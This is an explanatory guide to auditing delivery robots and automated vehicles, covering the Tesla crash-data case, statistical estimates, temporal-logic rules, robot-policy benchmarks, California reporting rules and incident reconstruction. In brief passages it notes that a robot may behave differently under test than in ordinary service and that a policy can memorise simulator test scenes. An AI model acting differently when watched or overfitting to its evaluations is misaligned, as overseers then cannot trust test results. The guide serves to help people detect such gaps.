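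Tesla's cars pack the data from a crash into a "snapshot", which engineers can turn into a video of what the system detected and planned. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the victims' side began asking for the data in May 2023, and Tesla found camera video and some log data but no snapshot. Tesla had searched its index for the identifiers of the car's computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

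In 2024 the victims' lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The lawyers' data expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected that this could start an update and destroy evidence. He instead worked from a forensic copy, a complete duplicate of the stored data. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, which the car had marked for deletion after uploading it. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

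Tesla admitted having had the data all along but called its failure to find it an honest mistake. The victims' side alleged that the company had hidden the data and tried to destroy it. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and analysing the data. It remained unclear what had happened to Tesla's own copy. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the central database. Jurors also saw a deposition in which a Tesla engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved (Bolado, 2025, *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*).

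In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. Both sides used the recovered data. The victims' lawyers argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. That November, Tesla was still asking an appeals court to overturn it, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

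If the company says it has no such record, the town should ask which systems it searched and which identifiers it used. The town should also compare the robot's list of uploads with the server's list of files received, and seek an explanation for any file that appears on only one. After a serious incident, the company should switch the robot off, keep it off the network and have a specialist copy its storage before anyone restarts it. A deposited fingerprint would have proved that Tesla's snapshot existed but could not have restored its contents.

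### Estimate the incidents that neither side recorded

Intact logs may still leave out incidents that nobody reported or that the software did not recognise. If the town and the company have each kept a list of incidents, the auditor can estimate how many are missing from both.

Suppose the company lists 60 occasions in the month when a robot blocked the pavement, the town lists 30 from complaints and inspections, and 18 appear on both. The company therefore recorded 18 of the town's 30, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 60 entries are 60% of the total, which must be about 100:

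60 × 30 ÷ 18 = 100

The two lists contain 60 + 30 − 18 = 72 different incidents, so about 28 of the estimated 100 are on neither. This figure is rough because only 18 incidents are on both lists. A standard formula for the sampling error gives a 95% range of about 76 to 121 total incidents.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on the town's list is no more likely than any other to be on the company's. But a robot that blocks a busy crossing for 20 minutes will probably be on both lists, and one that blocks a quiet lane for two minutes will probably be on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The same happens if the town forwards complaints to the company. If six of the 18 shared incidents reached the company only that way, removing them leaves 54 entries on the company's list and an overlap of 12. The estimate rises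 to 54 × 30 ÷ 12 = 135 incidents, 63 of them on neither list.

The estimate can also be too high. If inspectors concentrate on streets where the robots often lose their data connection, the town will mostly record incidents that the company misses. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If residents gave the wrong time for three incidents that were on both lists, the overlap should be 21 and the estimated total falls to about 86. The auditor should agree on what counts as a blockage before comparing the lists, and match entries by place and robot number as well as time.

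For each of the 12 incidents that only the town recorded, the auditor can ask for the robot's log from that time. If the log shows a ten-minute stop that the company never classed as an incident, the company needs to change how it classifies stops. If the log has a gap at that time, the auditor should recheck the sequence numbers and the deposited fingerprints.

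## Test the robot against its operating constraints and declared boundaries

Once a log has passed these checks, the auditor can use it to find out whether the robots kept to their limits. But the log covers only the situations the robots happened to meet, and a month may pass without a child stepping out from behind a parked van. The town needs to run trials to test how the robots handle situations like that.

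### Write each rule as a formula

A program needs each rule in an exact form. Engineers often use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements that change over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) sets out its building blocks, which are quantities that must not fall below zero and operators that specify when. For the town's speed cap, the quantity is 6 − v(t), where v(t) is the robot's speed in km/h at time t. The operator G means "at all times within", so the rule for a ten-hour day of 36,000 seconds is:

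G[0, 36000] (6 − v(t) ≥ 0)

Another operator, F, means "at some time within". If a permit gave robots two minutes to clear a blocked pavement, the formula would require F[0, 120] (the robot has moved away) to be true whenever a robot blocks the pavement.

The table puts other common constraints into words that a programmer could translate. The last two rows concern a humanoid in a shop.

| Constraint | Rule to check | Record | What could mislead the auditor |
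|---|---|---|---|
| Area | From 14:45 to 15:45 on school days, the robot stays at least 5 metres outside the school street | Position | Satellite errors beside buildings |
| Hours | Outside permitted hours, the robot does not move | Wheel speed and time | A wrong clock |
| Supervision | Whenever the robot moves in a public area, a trained supervisor is signed in | Robot log and staff sign-in | A supervisor who signed in and left |
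| Force | At all times, contact force stays below the declared maximum | Force readings | Short peaks between readings |

A force log can miss a brief impact. If an arm's impact peaks for 20 milliseconds and the log stores one reading every 100 milliseconds, it has a 20% chance of recording the peak. The robot should therefore log the highest force in each interval. Some robots estimate force from motor current instead of measuring it at the point of contact, so an inspector should have the arm strike a padded force gauge and compare the gauge's reading with the robot's estimate.

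A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close the robot came to the limit. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses a number that grows with the margin by which a record satisfies the formula. For the speed cap, this number is the lowest value of 6 − v(t) during the day. A top speed of 5.7 km/h gives 0.3, and 6.9 km/h gives −0.9. With the agreed tolerance of 0.2 km/h, −0.9 is a clear breach, but −0.1 is inconclusive.

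Times need the same care. A robot logged as leaving the school street at 14:44:50 appears to comply by ten seconds, but if the clock is 15 seconds slow, the robot left five seconds late.

An operator can run these formulas while its robots drive, or an auditor can run them afterwards. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes both uses. Live checking, which a permit could require, would let the operator correct a fault the same day. The auditor should still run the formulas independently, after testing the program that checks them on a copy of the log with a few invented breaches. The program should report any gap in the log as "unknown", because a formula that skips missing lines will count them as compliance.

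### Allow for measurement error

Suppose the company supplies only satellite positions, one every ten seconds, each with an independent error of about 3 metres along the robot's path. The auditor calculates speed by dividing the distance between two positions by ten seconds. Both positions contribute an error, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 metres, and 4.2 metres ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 0.42 metres a second ≈ 1.5 km/h

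With an error that large, the auditor cannot detect a small breach of a 6 km/h cap. A robot travelling at a steady 5.5 km/h would appear to exceed 6 km/h in about 37% of readings, or about 1,300 times in a ten-hour day. Even if the auditor counted only readings above 9 km/h, the same robot would produce about 40 false readings a day.

Measuring over 100 seconds cuts the error to about 0.15 km/h but can miss brief speeding. A robot that travels at 8 km/h for ten seconds and at 5.5 km/h for the other 90 averages 5.75 km/h, which is legal.

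Two satellite positions taken seconds apart often share most of their error, and the shared part cancels when the auditor subtracts one position from the other. But a signal that bounces off a building can shift one position by tens of metres. The auditor can measure the error on the town's streets by leaving a robot still for ten minutes and checking how far its logged position drifts.

To prove a small breach, the town needs wheel data backed by the inspector's timing. At 6 km/h a robot covers 50 metres in 30 seconds, so a timing error of half a second changes the calculated speed by only 0.1 km/h. Several timed runs with different robots would show whether the wheel readings are consistently high or low.

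Position data is better suited to checking the school street, especially with the 5-metre margin. If a reading puts a robot exactly on the boundary, the robot stayed 5 metres away only if the reading was off by at least 5 metres in that direction. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 metres, one that large occurs about 5% of the time. A run of readings halfway down the street leaves almost no doubt that the robot entered it.

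### Decide how many hours to check

A computer can check all 12,000 robot-hours for speeding. Auditors need to sample only when a person has to do the checking, such as watching video to see whether robots crowd pedestrians, or when the company limits access.

Suppose the auditor draws 300 robot-hours at random and finds no breach. If a share p of all robot-hours contained a breach, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 robot-hour in 100 contains a breach. In a month of 12,000 robot-hours, up to about 120 could still contain one.

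Dividing 3 by the number of clean hours gives roughly the upper bound, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean hours, a quarter of the month's total. One breach among the original 300 hours would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per 100.

The hours need to be drawn separately at random. Thirty whole robot-days also contain 300 hours and are easier to retrieve, but they are more likely to miss a problem confined to one robot. If one of the 40 robots has the wrong speed setting and speeds all day, 30 randomly drawn robot-days would miss that robot 47% of the time (0.975³⁰), while 300 separate hours would almost certainly include some of its work.

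Random sampling also works badly for rules that apply only at certain times. With 20 school days in the month, the street closure covers only 40 robots × 20 days × 1 hour = 800 robot-hours. A random sample of 300 hours from the whole month would include about 20 of them. Even if none showed a breach, that would only rule out a breach rate above about 14%, so the town should check all 800.

### Look for conditions in which learned policies fail

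Trials should focus on conditions where the robot is likely to fail. Recent tests of robot foundation models give some guidance, particularly for humanoids that handle goods. Most of these models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on simulated robot-arm tasks, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of them.

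| Model | Original conditions | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 92.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 80.0% |

Instructions also had surprisingly little effect on what the models did. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction. When the instruction named a different target, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the model still tended to go for the original object. If a shop declares that its humanoid will leave a certain shelf alone when told to, it should therefore expect the audit to include a trial in which only the instruction changes.

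Newer models have improved unevenly. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 88.1% with noisy camera images but 9.8% when the camera moved. *Leap-VLA* (November 2026) still found that its policy typically failed on changed instructions by going back to the task it had learned in training.

A steady score can be misleading. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording the instructions cut the success rate of the two-armed version of the model π0.5 by 63.6% relative to its normal level. The success rate of another model, ACT, hardly changed, but the researchers suspect that it ignores the instructions.

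Physical robots show the same unevenness. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that π0 succeeded about 72% of the time in familiar conditions and lost only about 13% with unfamiliar objects, while ACT fell from 48% to 5%. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested robots with a camera position they had not been trained on. The improved method closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts but succeeded in only 14 of 30 on a headphone-stand task, where the standard method succeeded in 5.

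All these robots were handling objects, so their success rates do not apply to a delivery robot crossing a road, but the results do suggest what to vary. As well as testing in rain and darkness, an auditor should start the robot from awkward angles and repeat the trials after a technician has replaced a camera or a collision has knocked one out of alignment. For a humanoid that takes spoken orders, the auditor should also vary the wording. *RoboLab* (2026) tests each task with vague, ordinary and specific instructions, on the reasoning that a robot that has understood the task should do about equally well with all three.

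### Design the street trials

Suppose the town wants to test whether a robot stops before touching a child-sized dummy that slides out from behind a van. It could vary the light, slope, load, dummy height and distance. With four values for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, more than a part-time inspector can test. A standard design covers every pair of values, such as dusk with the steepest slope, in only 16 trials, but it may miss a fault that appears only when three particular conditions occur together.

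Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, used earlier results to choose later trials. They ran 2,331 physical trials on three tasks, varying the object's position, the table height and the camera. After each trial, they used a statistical model to predict the robot's score in every untested condition and select the most informative trial to run next. With a limit of 100 trials, this method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer than random selection, and it helped identify the ranges of conditions in which the robot was likely to fail.

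The town could use the same method to find weak spots, but it shouldn't calculate a failure rate from those trials, because the program picks conditions for how informative they are, not for how well they represent ordinary service. To estimate a failure rate, the town would need a second set of trials drawn at random from the declared conditions.

Liao and colleagues note that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. Fourteen passes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 19%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 straight passes, because a robot that failed 5% of the time would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing them all. At five minutes each, 59 trials take about five hours. To rule out rates above 1%, the town would need 299 straight passes, which would take about 25 hours.

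The result applies only to the conditions tested, so 59 passes on a dry afternoon are little evidence of how the robot will behave on a wet evening. Drawing the conditions at random from the declared range extends the result to that range, but only as an average, which can hide a dangerous exception. If the robot always fails on a wet slope at dusk, and that combination makes up 2% of the declared conditions, 59 random trials will miss it about 30% of the time. Any combination that worries the auditor should have its own set of trials. Repeating the same scenario also matters, because a policy that makes random choices can pass once and fail the next time.

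The parties should fix the number of trials in advance and report every one. Suppose a robot fails 5% of the time and its operator may start again after each failed set of 59 trials. After 14 sets, the operator would have about an even chance of at least one perfect set to show the council. If the robot fails once in the town's set, it is fair to continue to 93 trials if the parties agreed to this beforehand. One failure in 93 trials supports the same 5% limit as none in 59.

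The town should also test whether people can stop the robot and whether it recovers safely. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a set of tests of robot controllability, checks whether a robot stays within its rules, recovers, leaves a usable record and lets a person override it when something goes wrong. In a street trial, the inspector might cut the data connection while the robot is halfway over a crossing, or press the emergency stop as it goes downhill. These trials need a closed street and barriers. Yang and colleagues recount that a Unitree H1 humanoid lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment.

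### Test without warning

An operator that knows the date of a trial can send its newest robot with clean sensors and put its best remote staff on duty. The town can avoid this by placing an ordinary delivery order. If an official orders lunch at 14:50 to a house just beyond the closed street, cutting through that street would shorten the robot's trip. The official can photograph the robot as it arrives, and the auditor can later request the logs for that hour and several others, so the company doesn't know which delivery was the test.

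The permit should allow such orders and a few harmless actions by volunteers, such as standing in the robot's path or walking beside it for three streets. Inspectors shouldn't create dangerous situations among people who haven't agreed to take part. Unannounced tests are less controlled, since another pedestrian may block the shortcut the official hoped to observe. Unannounced tests work best for rules the robot can break without endangering anyone.

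A robot may behave differently under test than in ordinary service, so the auditor should compare trial results with field logs from the same software version. If the robots always stopped at least 80 centimetres from the dummy but often came within 40 centimetres of people on the street, the trials missed something. Pedestrians may walk towards the robots, or the trial robots may have had cleaner sensors.

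### How far to trust a simulation

Simulated trials are inexpensive and nobody gets hurt, so a company can run thousands of cases in which a child runs into the road. The value of the results depends on how closely the simulator matches real streets.

The robot company X Square Robot has tried to measure how well simulated tests match real ones. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator whose robot arms follow the same commands as the real arms to within millimetres. Scores in the simulator and on real robots had a correlation of 0.84, so the simulated scores account for roughly 71% of the variation in the real ones (0.84 squared). This is useful for comparing tasks or versions, but it does not show that the scores are equal. A simulator whose failure rate was always double the real one would have a correlation of 1.

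Even a simulator that gets the success rate right may show the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks whether simulators that are learned models reproduce how a robot fails, at what stage and under which conditions. In one example, the robot fails while placing an object, but the simulator shows it failing while carrying the object. In a street audit, the equivalent might be a simulator that correctly predicts ten failures in 1,000 crossings but shows the robots starting late, whereas the real robots stop in front of cars.

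A company can also train its robots, deliberately or not, to do well in one simulator. *X2Real* warns that a policy can memorise particular scenes because simulated scenes repeat exactly, so it keeps training scenes separate from test scenes. Its strongest policy succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those in training and 34.3% of the time in other conditions. The town should choose its scenarios after the company has fixed the software version, and replace them once the company has seen them.

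The town can then check the simulator against real crossings. If the company simulates 1,000 crossings, the auditor could pick 30 at random, add the ten closest calls, and repeat all 40 with real robots and a dummy. If the robots passed all 40 in simulation but failed three in the real tests, the company should explain the difference before the town relies on the other 960 simulated results.

### Three studies of how to audit robots

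Auditors have few earlier robot audits to learn from. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that looked at how an AI system's parts work together. Only four (6.9%) covered robots, and about two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method without applying an existing one. Davis, Martin and Moon draw a lesson from aerospace, where auditors test for faults at the level where they occur. For a robotaxi, that means testing the whole car with its remote staff, even if the perception software scores well.

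*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes a method for auditing behaviour that is hard to write as a formula. Several human auditors watch a robot's movements in short segments and mark each segment as acceptable or not. The robot comes with a sheet that lists, for each task, the share of segments marked acceptable and how much the auditors disagreed. An illustrative sheet gives one task 0.87 ± 0.11 and another 0.52 ± 0.08, so a user would choose the robot for the first task and avoid it for the second.

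Bharadhwaj did not test the method. The proposal also has people watch the robot during training and change its goals when it misbehaves, which Bharadhwaj concedes nobody can do for hours or days. A town could still use the marking method on video clips, for instance to judge whether robots intimidate people. But the sheet should list serious events separately, because a high share of acceptable segments can hide them. If a robot hits someone during a ten-minute trip divided into ten-second segments, 59 of the 60 segments may be fine, for a score of 98%.

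Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, tried out an audit on GARMI, a humanoid robot that researchers are developing to help elderly people. They examined its vision system, which tracks a patient's body and facial expression during rehabilitation exercises. The robot stops the exercise if the software detects pain. The auditors worked with the project lead, a robotics researcher and the team's ethicists. They mapped the system's development, inspected documents and responsibilities, and sent a questionnaire based on European guidelines for trustworthy AI.

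They found that the team had thought hard about the ethics of the design but did not yet have enough records of its data and models for anyone to audit the whole system. They also asked the team to show explicitly that the vision system complied with the GDPR. This pilot examined the paperwork and did not measure how often the robot recognises pain. A trial to measure that would have to include patients whose faces show little expression, such as someone with facial paralysis after a stroke.

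Local auditors can borrow two ideas from Benbouzid and colleagues. They mark on a diagram which stages they audited and which they could not audit for lack of records, so a reader can see how much the audit covered. They also separate compliance tests, which compare a system with its own specification, from custom tests, which auditors design when the developers' tests miss something. In the invented town, checking the speed log is a compliance test, and the lunch order is a custom one. Custom tests find more blind spots but make different auditors' results harder to compare.

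Two members of that team went on to audit robots that clean hospital ventilation systems. *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) turned the EU law's duties on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into specific checks for an auditor. The robots learn by trial and error, which makes their decisions hard to explain, and responsibility for the robots is divided among several organisations. The study found that auditing helped most when it began early in development. It also concluded that existing audit methods, mostly designed for software, were insufficient for these robots because evidence from simulation does not guarantee safety in a real building. A town that receives a safety report should therefore ask which results came from simulation and which came from tests on the robot itself.

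### Why a trial cannot prove "cannot"

A single trial can refute a claim that a robot cannot do something. If the company declares that its robots cannot follow a person, and one of them follows a volunteer around three corners, changing its planned route each time, the claim is false.

No number of failed attempts to make a robot follow someone can prove that it never does. Suppose a robot follows someone in 1% of suitable encounters. An auditor who stages 59 encounters has a 55% chance of never seeing it happen (0.99⁵⁹), yet a fleet with 1,000 such encounters a month would follow about ten people. The auditor may also have missed the condition that triggers the behaviour, such as a pedestrian in a brightly coloured coat. The audit report should state that the robots did not follow anyone in 59 encounters of a described kind.

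Unless the robot plainly lacks the hardware, the auditor should therefore combine trials with a search for the means to do the forbidden thing.

The search starts with the robot's parts. If the robot has a microphone that isn't on the parts list, the company needs to explain it, even if it says the microphone is switched off. The auditor then compares the programs on the robot with the declared software and asks what each undeclared program does. Some functions may be present but disabled, such as a "follow me" mode that warehouse staff use when loading. As with the speed setting, it matters who can change this, so the auditor should try to enable the mode with an ordinary employee's account. If a remote worker can turn it on with one click, the robot has only been instructed not to follow people, even if the company declares that it cannot.

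A large learned model may recognise faces even though no program on the robot is called face matching, so the auditor needs behavioural trials to detect functions like this. A volunteer could visit a robot several times on Monday, return on Tuesday in different clothes, and see whether the robot treats them differently from a stranger. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence that the robot can't recognise faces, because it might store the match without acting on it.

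Network traffic can reveal some of what a robot sends to other computers. The company can connect a test robot through equipment that the auditor controls, or supply records from its own network gateway. Encryption usually hides the content, but the auditor can still see the destination, the time and the amount of data. The model request list implies about 1.3 GB a day per robot for state records, triggered clips and random clips. If a robot uploads 9 GB in a day, the extra 7.7 GB could hold nearly three and a half hours of video. The extra data may have an innocent explanation, such as live images for remote staff, which the auditor can check against the remote-desk log.

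Low traffic doesn't prove that the company is complying. A face template, the list of numbers that software uses to compare faces, can take up 2 kB, about as much as two state records. A robot could also store data for weeks before uploading it at the depot. To check the promise that the robots keep no face templates, the auditor therefore needs to inspect the data stored on the robots and the servers as well as the traffic between them.

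## Examine the interventions and incidents

Trials cover only the situations an auditor thought to stage. To find out what else goes wrong, the town asks the company for records of every intervention and incident from the past few months, along with the hours driven, the software versions and the number of remote staff on duty. The auditor looks for patterns in the counts, then picks one incident and works out why it happened.

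### California changes what it counts

Operators of two fleets that perform identically can report very different numbers if they define an event differently. Until April 2026, companies that tested automated cars in California reported "disengagements" once a year. As the California Assembly Transportation Committee explains, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The companies judged for themselves when safety required a takeover.

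California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped these reports because they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The department had also considered a broader definition that would have counted any takeover the test driver thought appropriate. That abandoned wording still appears in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the new rules. The table applies each version to three takeovers on one test drive.

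| Takeover | Old rule | Abandoned wording | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A cyclist wobbles and the driver takes over, though nothing has malfunctioned | Counts if safety required it | Counts | Does not count |
| The driver takes over to park for lunch | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

The same drive therefore produces one or two events under the old rule, three under the abandoned wording and one under the current rule.

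California DMV's testing rules now define three categories of event that replace disengagements. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies two of them to cars in ordinary service.

| Event | Definition and threshold | Required details | Permits and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the automated system from driving reliably, and the person in the driver's seat takes over in response | Date, time, coordinates, cause in plain language | Testing with a driver, monthly; Level 3 cars in service, quarterly |
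| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so somebody must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Date, time, coordinates, vehicle number, speed limit, minutes stopped, attempts to move it, how it left, effect on emergency crews and rail tracks, other stuck cars within 50 metres | Driverless testing, monthly; Level 4 and 5 cars in service, quarterly |
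| Hard braking | The automated system cuts speed by at least 3 metres a second, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Date, time, coordinates, vehicle number, type of object, its distance and closing speed, speed lost, peak braking | Both kinds of testing, monthly |

Companies must also report their mileage in autonomous mode, which allows rates to be calculated. The monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, so the new figures go back only a few months and cannot extend the old disengagement series.

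The new details are useful to cities. Coordinates to four decimal places locate an event to within about 11 metres, close enough to match it with a dispatch record. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, welcomed the details about emergency crews and rail operations. But companies may leave out the date, place and vehicle number for privately owned cars in non-commercial use. Covington also points out that the state reports overlap with federal crash reports, so a city that adds the two together will count some crashes twice.

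Each definition also leaves gaps. If a test driver swerves to avoid a cyclist whom the software misjudged, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned and report no system failure. The old rule would have counted that takeover because safety required it. A driverless car that develops a fault and pulls in to the kerb is not blocking a traffic lane, so it does not count as immobilised.

A car can block a lane for 20 minutes without counting as immobilised if a remote assistant's advice eventually gets it moving. Many of the stops during San Francisco's power cut would probably not have counted, since the committee reports that the cars ultimately completed their trips. The rules also measure an immobilisation only until a person starts to drive the car. If the car stops at 14:00, a worker gets in at 14:10 and the lane is clear at 14:18, the report will show ten minutes. The rules do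 not make clear when the measurement should end if the car is towed away without anyone driving it.

The DMV has good reason to watch hard braking, because rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022, according to a study the committee cites. Companies can enter "no recognized object" as the trigger for the braking, and a company that does so often may have cars that brake for no reason. The threshold is fairly high, although braking at exactly 5 m/s² for half a second slows a car by only 2.5 metres a second. The 35 mph condition matters more to cities, because it excludes the 25 mph streets where many people walk.

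The invented town cannot use this threshold, because a robot travelling at 6 km/h (1.7 metres a second) cannot slow by 3 metres a second. The town could instead count every time a robot slows by more than 1 metre a second within half a second, and every stop of more than two minutes that leaves too little room for a wheelchair. It should settle these definitions before it asks for the history, and have the company recount earlier months if the definitions change.

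### Remote assistance and remote driving

California also separates remote assistance from remote driving by who controls the car's motion. The two overlap somewhat, because a remote assistant can alert the car that it needs to make a safe stop and must be able to halt it in its path.

When a command's label is in doubt, the auditor can ask what would happen if the connection dropped just after the command arrived. A robot told to "pass the van on the left" could still choose its speed and stop for a child, while a robot under joystick control would have nobody driving it. The auditor can also check how often commands are sent. A worker who sends instructions such as "turn 5 degrees left, forward 20 centimetres" 30 times in a minute is steering the robot, even if the company's software logs each one as advice.

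The two kinds of work should leave different records.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The robot's question, the images the worker saw, the answer | Every steering, speed and brake command, with the video the driver saw |
| Timing | When each message left and arrived, and the age of the images | The delay from camera to screen and from command to wheels, throughout |
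| Response | Whether the robot followed, changed or rejected the advice | The motion that followed, and what the robot did if the connection weakened |
| Person | Training for that type of request | Training, licence and hours on shift |

Delay is a greater danger in remote driving. At 40 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second, so a driver who sees the street half a second late will start braking at least 5.6 metres too late. California requires the safety case to give the average and maximum delay between a driverless car and its remote assistants. An auditor should compare those figures with the delays on the day of an incident, when the network may have been much slower.

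Companies in California must keep a list of the requests that each assistant is trained to answer. After an incident like the one in Austin, where an agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus, an auditor could use such a list to check whether the agent was qualified to answer that kind of question. The committee also notes that remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for only 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, while remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit. Taxi drivers in the state must take a long break after 12 hours of driving. An auditor should therefore ask for shift records as well as training records.

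Successful remote assistance does not count as an event under California's new rules. A robotaxi could request remote assistance 20 times a day, get moving again each time and add nothing to the state's totals. A city that wants to know how much a fleet depends on people has to get the company's own records of its remote staff.

### Compare two months

In the invented town, people intervened 24 times in one period and 36 times in the next, with 12,000 robot-hours in each. The rate rose by half, from 2 to 3 interventions per 1,000 robot-hours, and a councillor might well ask what had gone wrong.

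Chance could explain the rise. If interventions happen independently and at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of a monthly count is roughly its square root. For the difference between two counts, it is the square root of their sum:

√(24 + 36) ≈ 7.7

The difference of 12 is only about 1.5 standard deviations. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would appear in about 15% of comparisons. The second count would have needed to reach 40 to pass the usual 5% test.

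The same figures are consistent with anything from a 10% fall in the underlying rate to a rise of about 150%, so they don't show that the robots are as good as before. The town needs more data. If the two rates each persisted for three months, the counts would be 72 and 108, a difference of 36, or 2.7 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance.

Interventions often come in clusters, which makes chance differences larger. If roadworks typically trap three robots at once, the standard deviation rises to about 13, and a difference of 12 could easily arise by chance. The auditor should check how many separate causes produced the 36 interventions before relying on the formula.

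Moving robots to a different area can also raise the total, for example if the company sends some of them to a new district with steep, narrow pavements.

| Area | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Original streets | 10 interventions in 10,000 hours | 8 in 8,000 hours |
| New district | 14 in 2,000 hours | 28 in 4,000 hours |
| Total | 24 in 12,000 hours | 36 in 12,000 hours |

The rate stayed at 1 per 1,000 hours in the original streets and 7 in the new district, so the robots got no worse in either place. The company sent them to the harder streets more often. The town may still want to restrict them there, since a rate seven times as high suggests that the new district is close to the limit of what the robots can handle. Similar tables for rain, darkness and software version would show other changes that don't show up in the total.

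### What a low count can mean

A fleet may have few interventions because its robots are capable or because its staff aren't paying attention. An inattentive driver adds miles to a company's record but hardly any takeovers until there is a crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person in the driver's seat was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had failed to monitor the road and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly.

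Staffing and instructions also affect the number of interventions. If the company tells remote staff to wait five minutes before helping a stuck robot, some robots will free themselves and the number will fall, but pedestrians will have to walk around stuck robots for longer. A town that fined the company for each intervention would encourage this delay. It is better to penalise blockages, which leaves staff free to clear them.

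Reviewers can use the random video clips from the model request list to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose they watch the month's 100 hours of clips and see three robots block the pavement for more than two minutes. Scaled up to 12,000 hours, that suggests about 360 blockages. An estimate from three sightings is rough, with a 95% range of about 70 to 1,050, but even the low end is about three times the 24 interventions the company recorded.

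Some of those robots may have moved off without help. For the others, the auditor can check whether they requested help and how long they waited. If requests went unanswered for ten minutes, the company probably has too few staff. If the robots never requested help, the software does not detect that they are in the way, and hiring more staff would not help much unless the staff also monitored robots that had not requested help. The auditor can test this by having a volunteer stand in front of a robot, without telling the remote desk, and timing the response.

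### Reconstruct one incident

Counts can help the auditor find a problem but seldom show its cause. *Robot Accident Investigation* recommends the procedure that investigators use in other industries, which is to gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and, if necessary, make remedies. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what would prevent it from happening again. National air-crash inquiries can take years, but the paper notes that airlines and hospitals investigate many smaller events themselves, including near misses, within days or weeks. A town can reasonably aim for investigations of this smaller scale.

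The framework uses why-because analysis, which works backwards from the accident. Investigators propose a cause and ask whether the accident would still have happened without it. They also include events that should have happened but did not, such as an alarm sounding. They then draw the causes as a diagram, often with several branches.

Suppose one of the town's robots gets stuck in a crowd outside a bakery on a December evening. It prompts a remote worker to say whether the path is clear, the worker answers yes, and the robot moves forward and knocks over a woman who has crouched to tie her shoe.

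The company first preserves the robot's storage, as after any serious incident, along with the remote desk's records. The town collects evidence the company does not hold, including photographs of where the robot ended up, the names of witnesses and the bakery's camera footage, which the shop may record over within days.

Next, the auditor aligns the clocks. The robot starts to move at 17:40:12 in its own log and at 17:42:22 on the bakery's camera, so the camera's clock is 2 minutes 10 seconds ahead. The auditor compares when messages were sent and received, and finds that the remote desk's clock is four seconds behind. Converting all times to the robot's clock gives this timeline.

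| Event | Source | Recorded time | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sends an image of a clear path | Robot | 17:40:02 | 17:40:02 |
| The woman crouches | Bakery camera | 17:42:16 | 17:40:06 |
| The worker answers "clear" | Remote desk | 17:40:05 | 17:40:09 |
| The robot starts to move | Robot | 17:40:12 | 17:40:12 |
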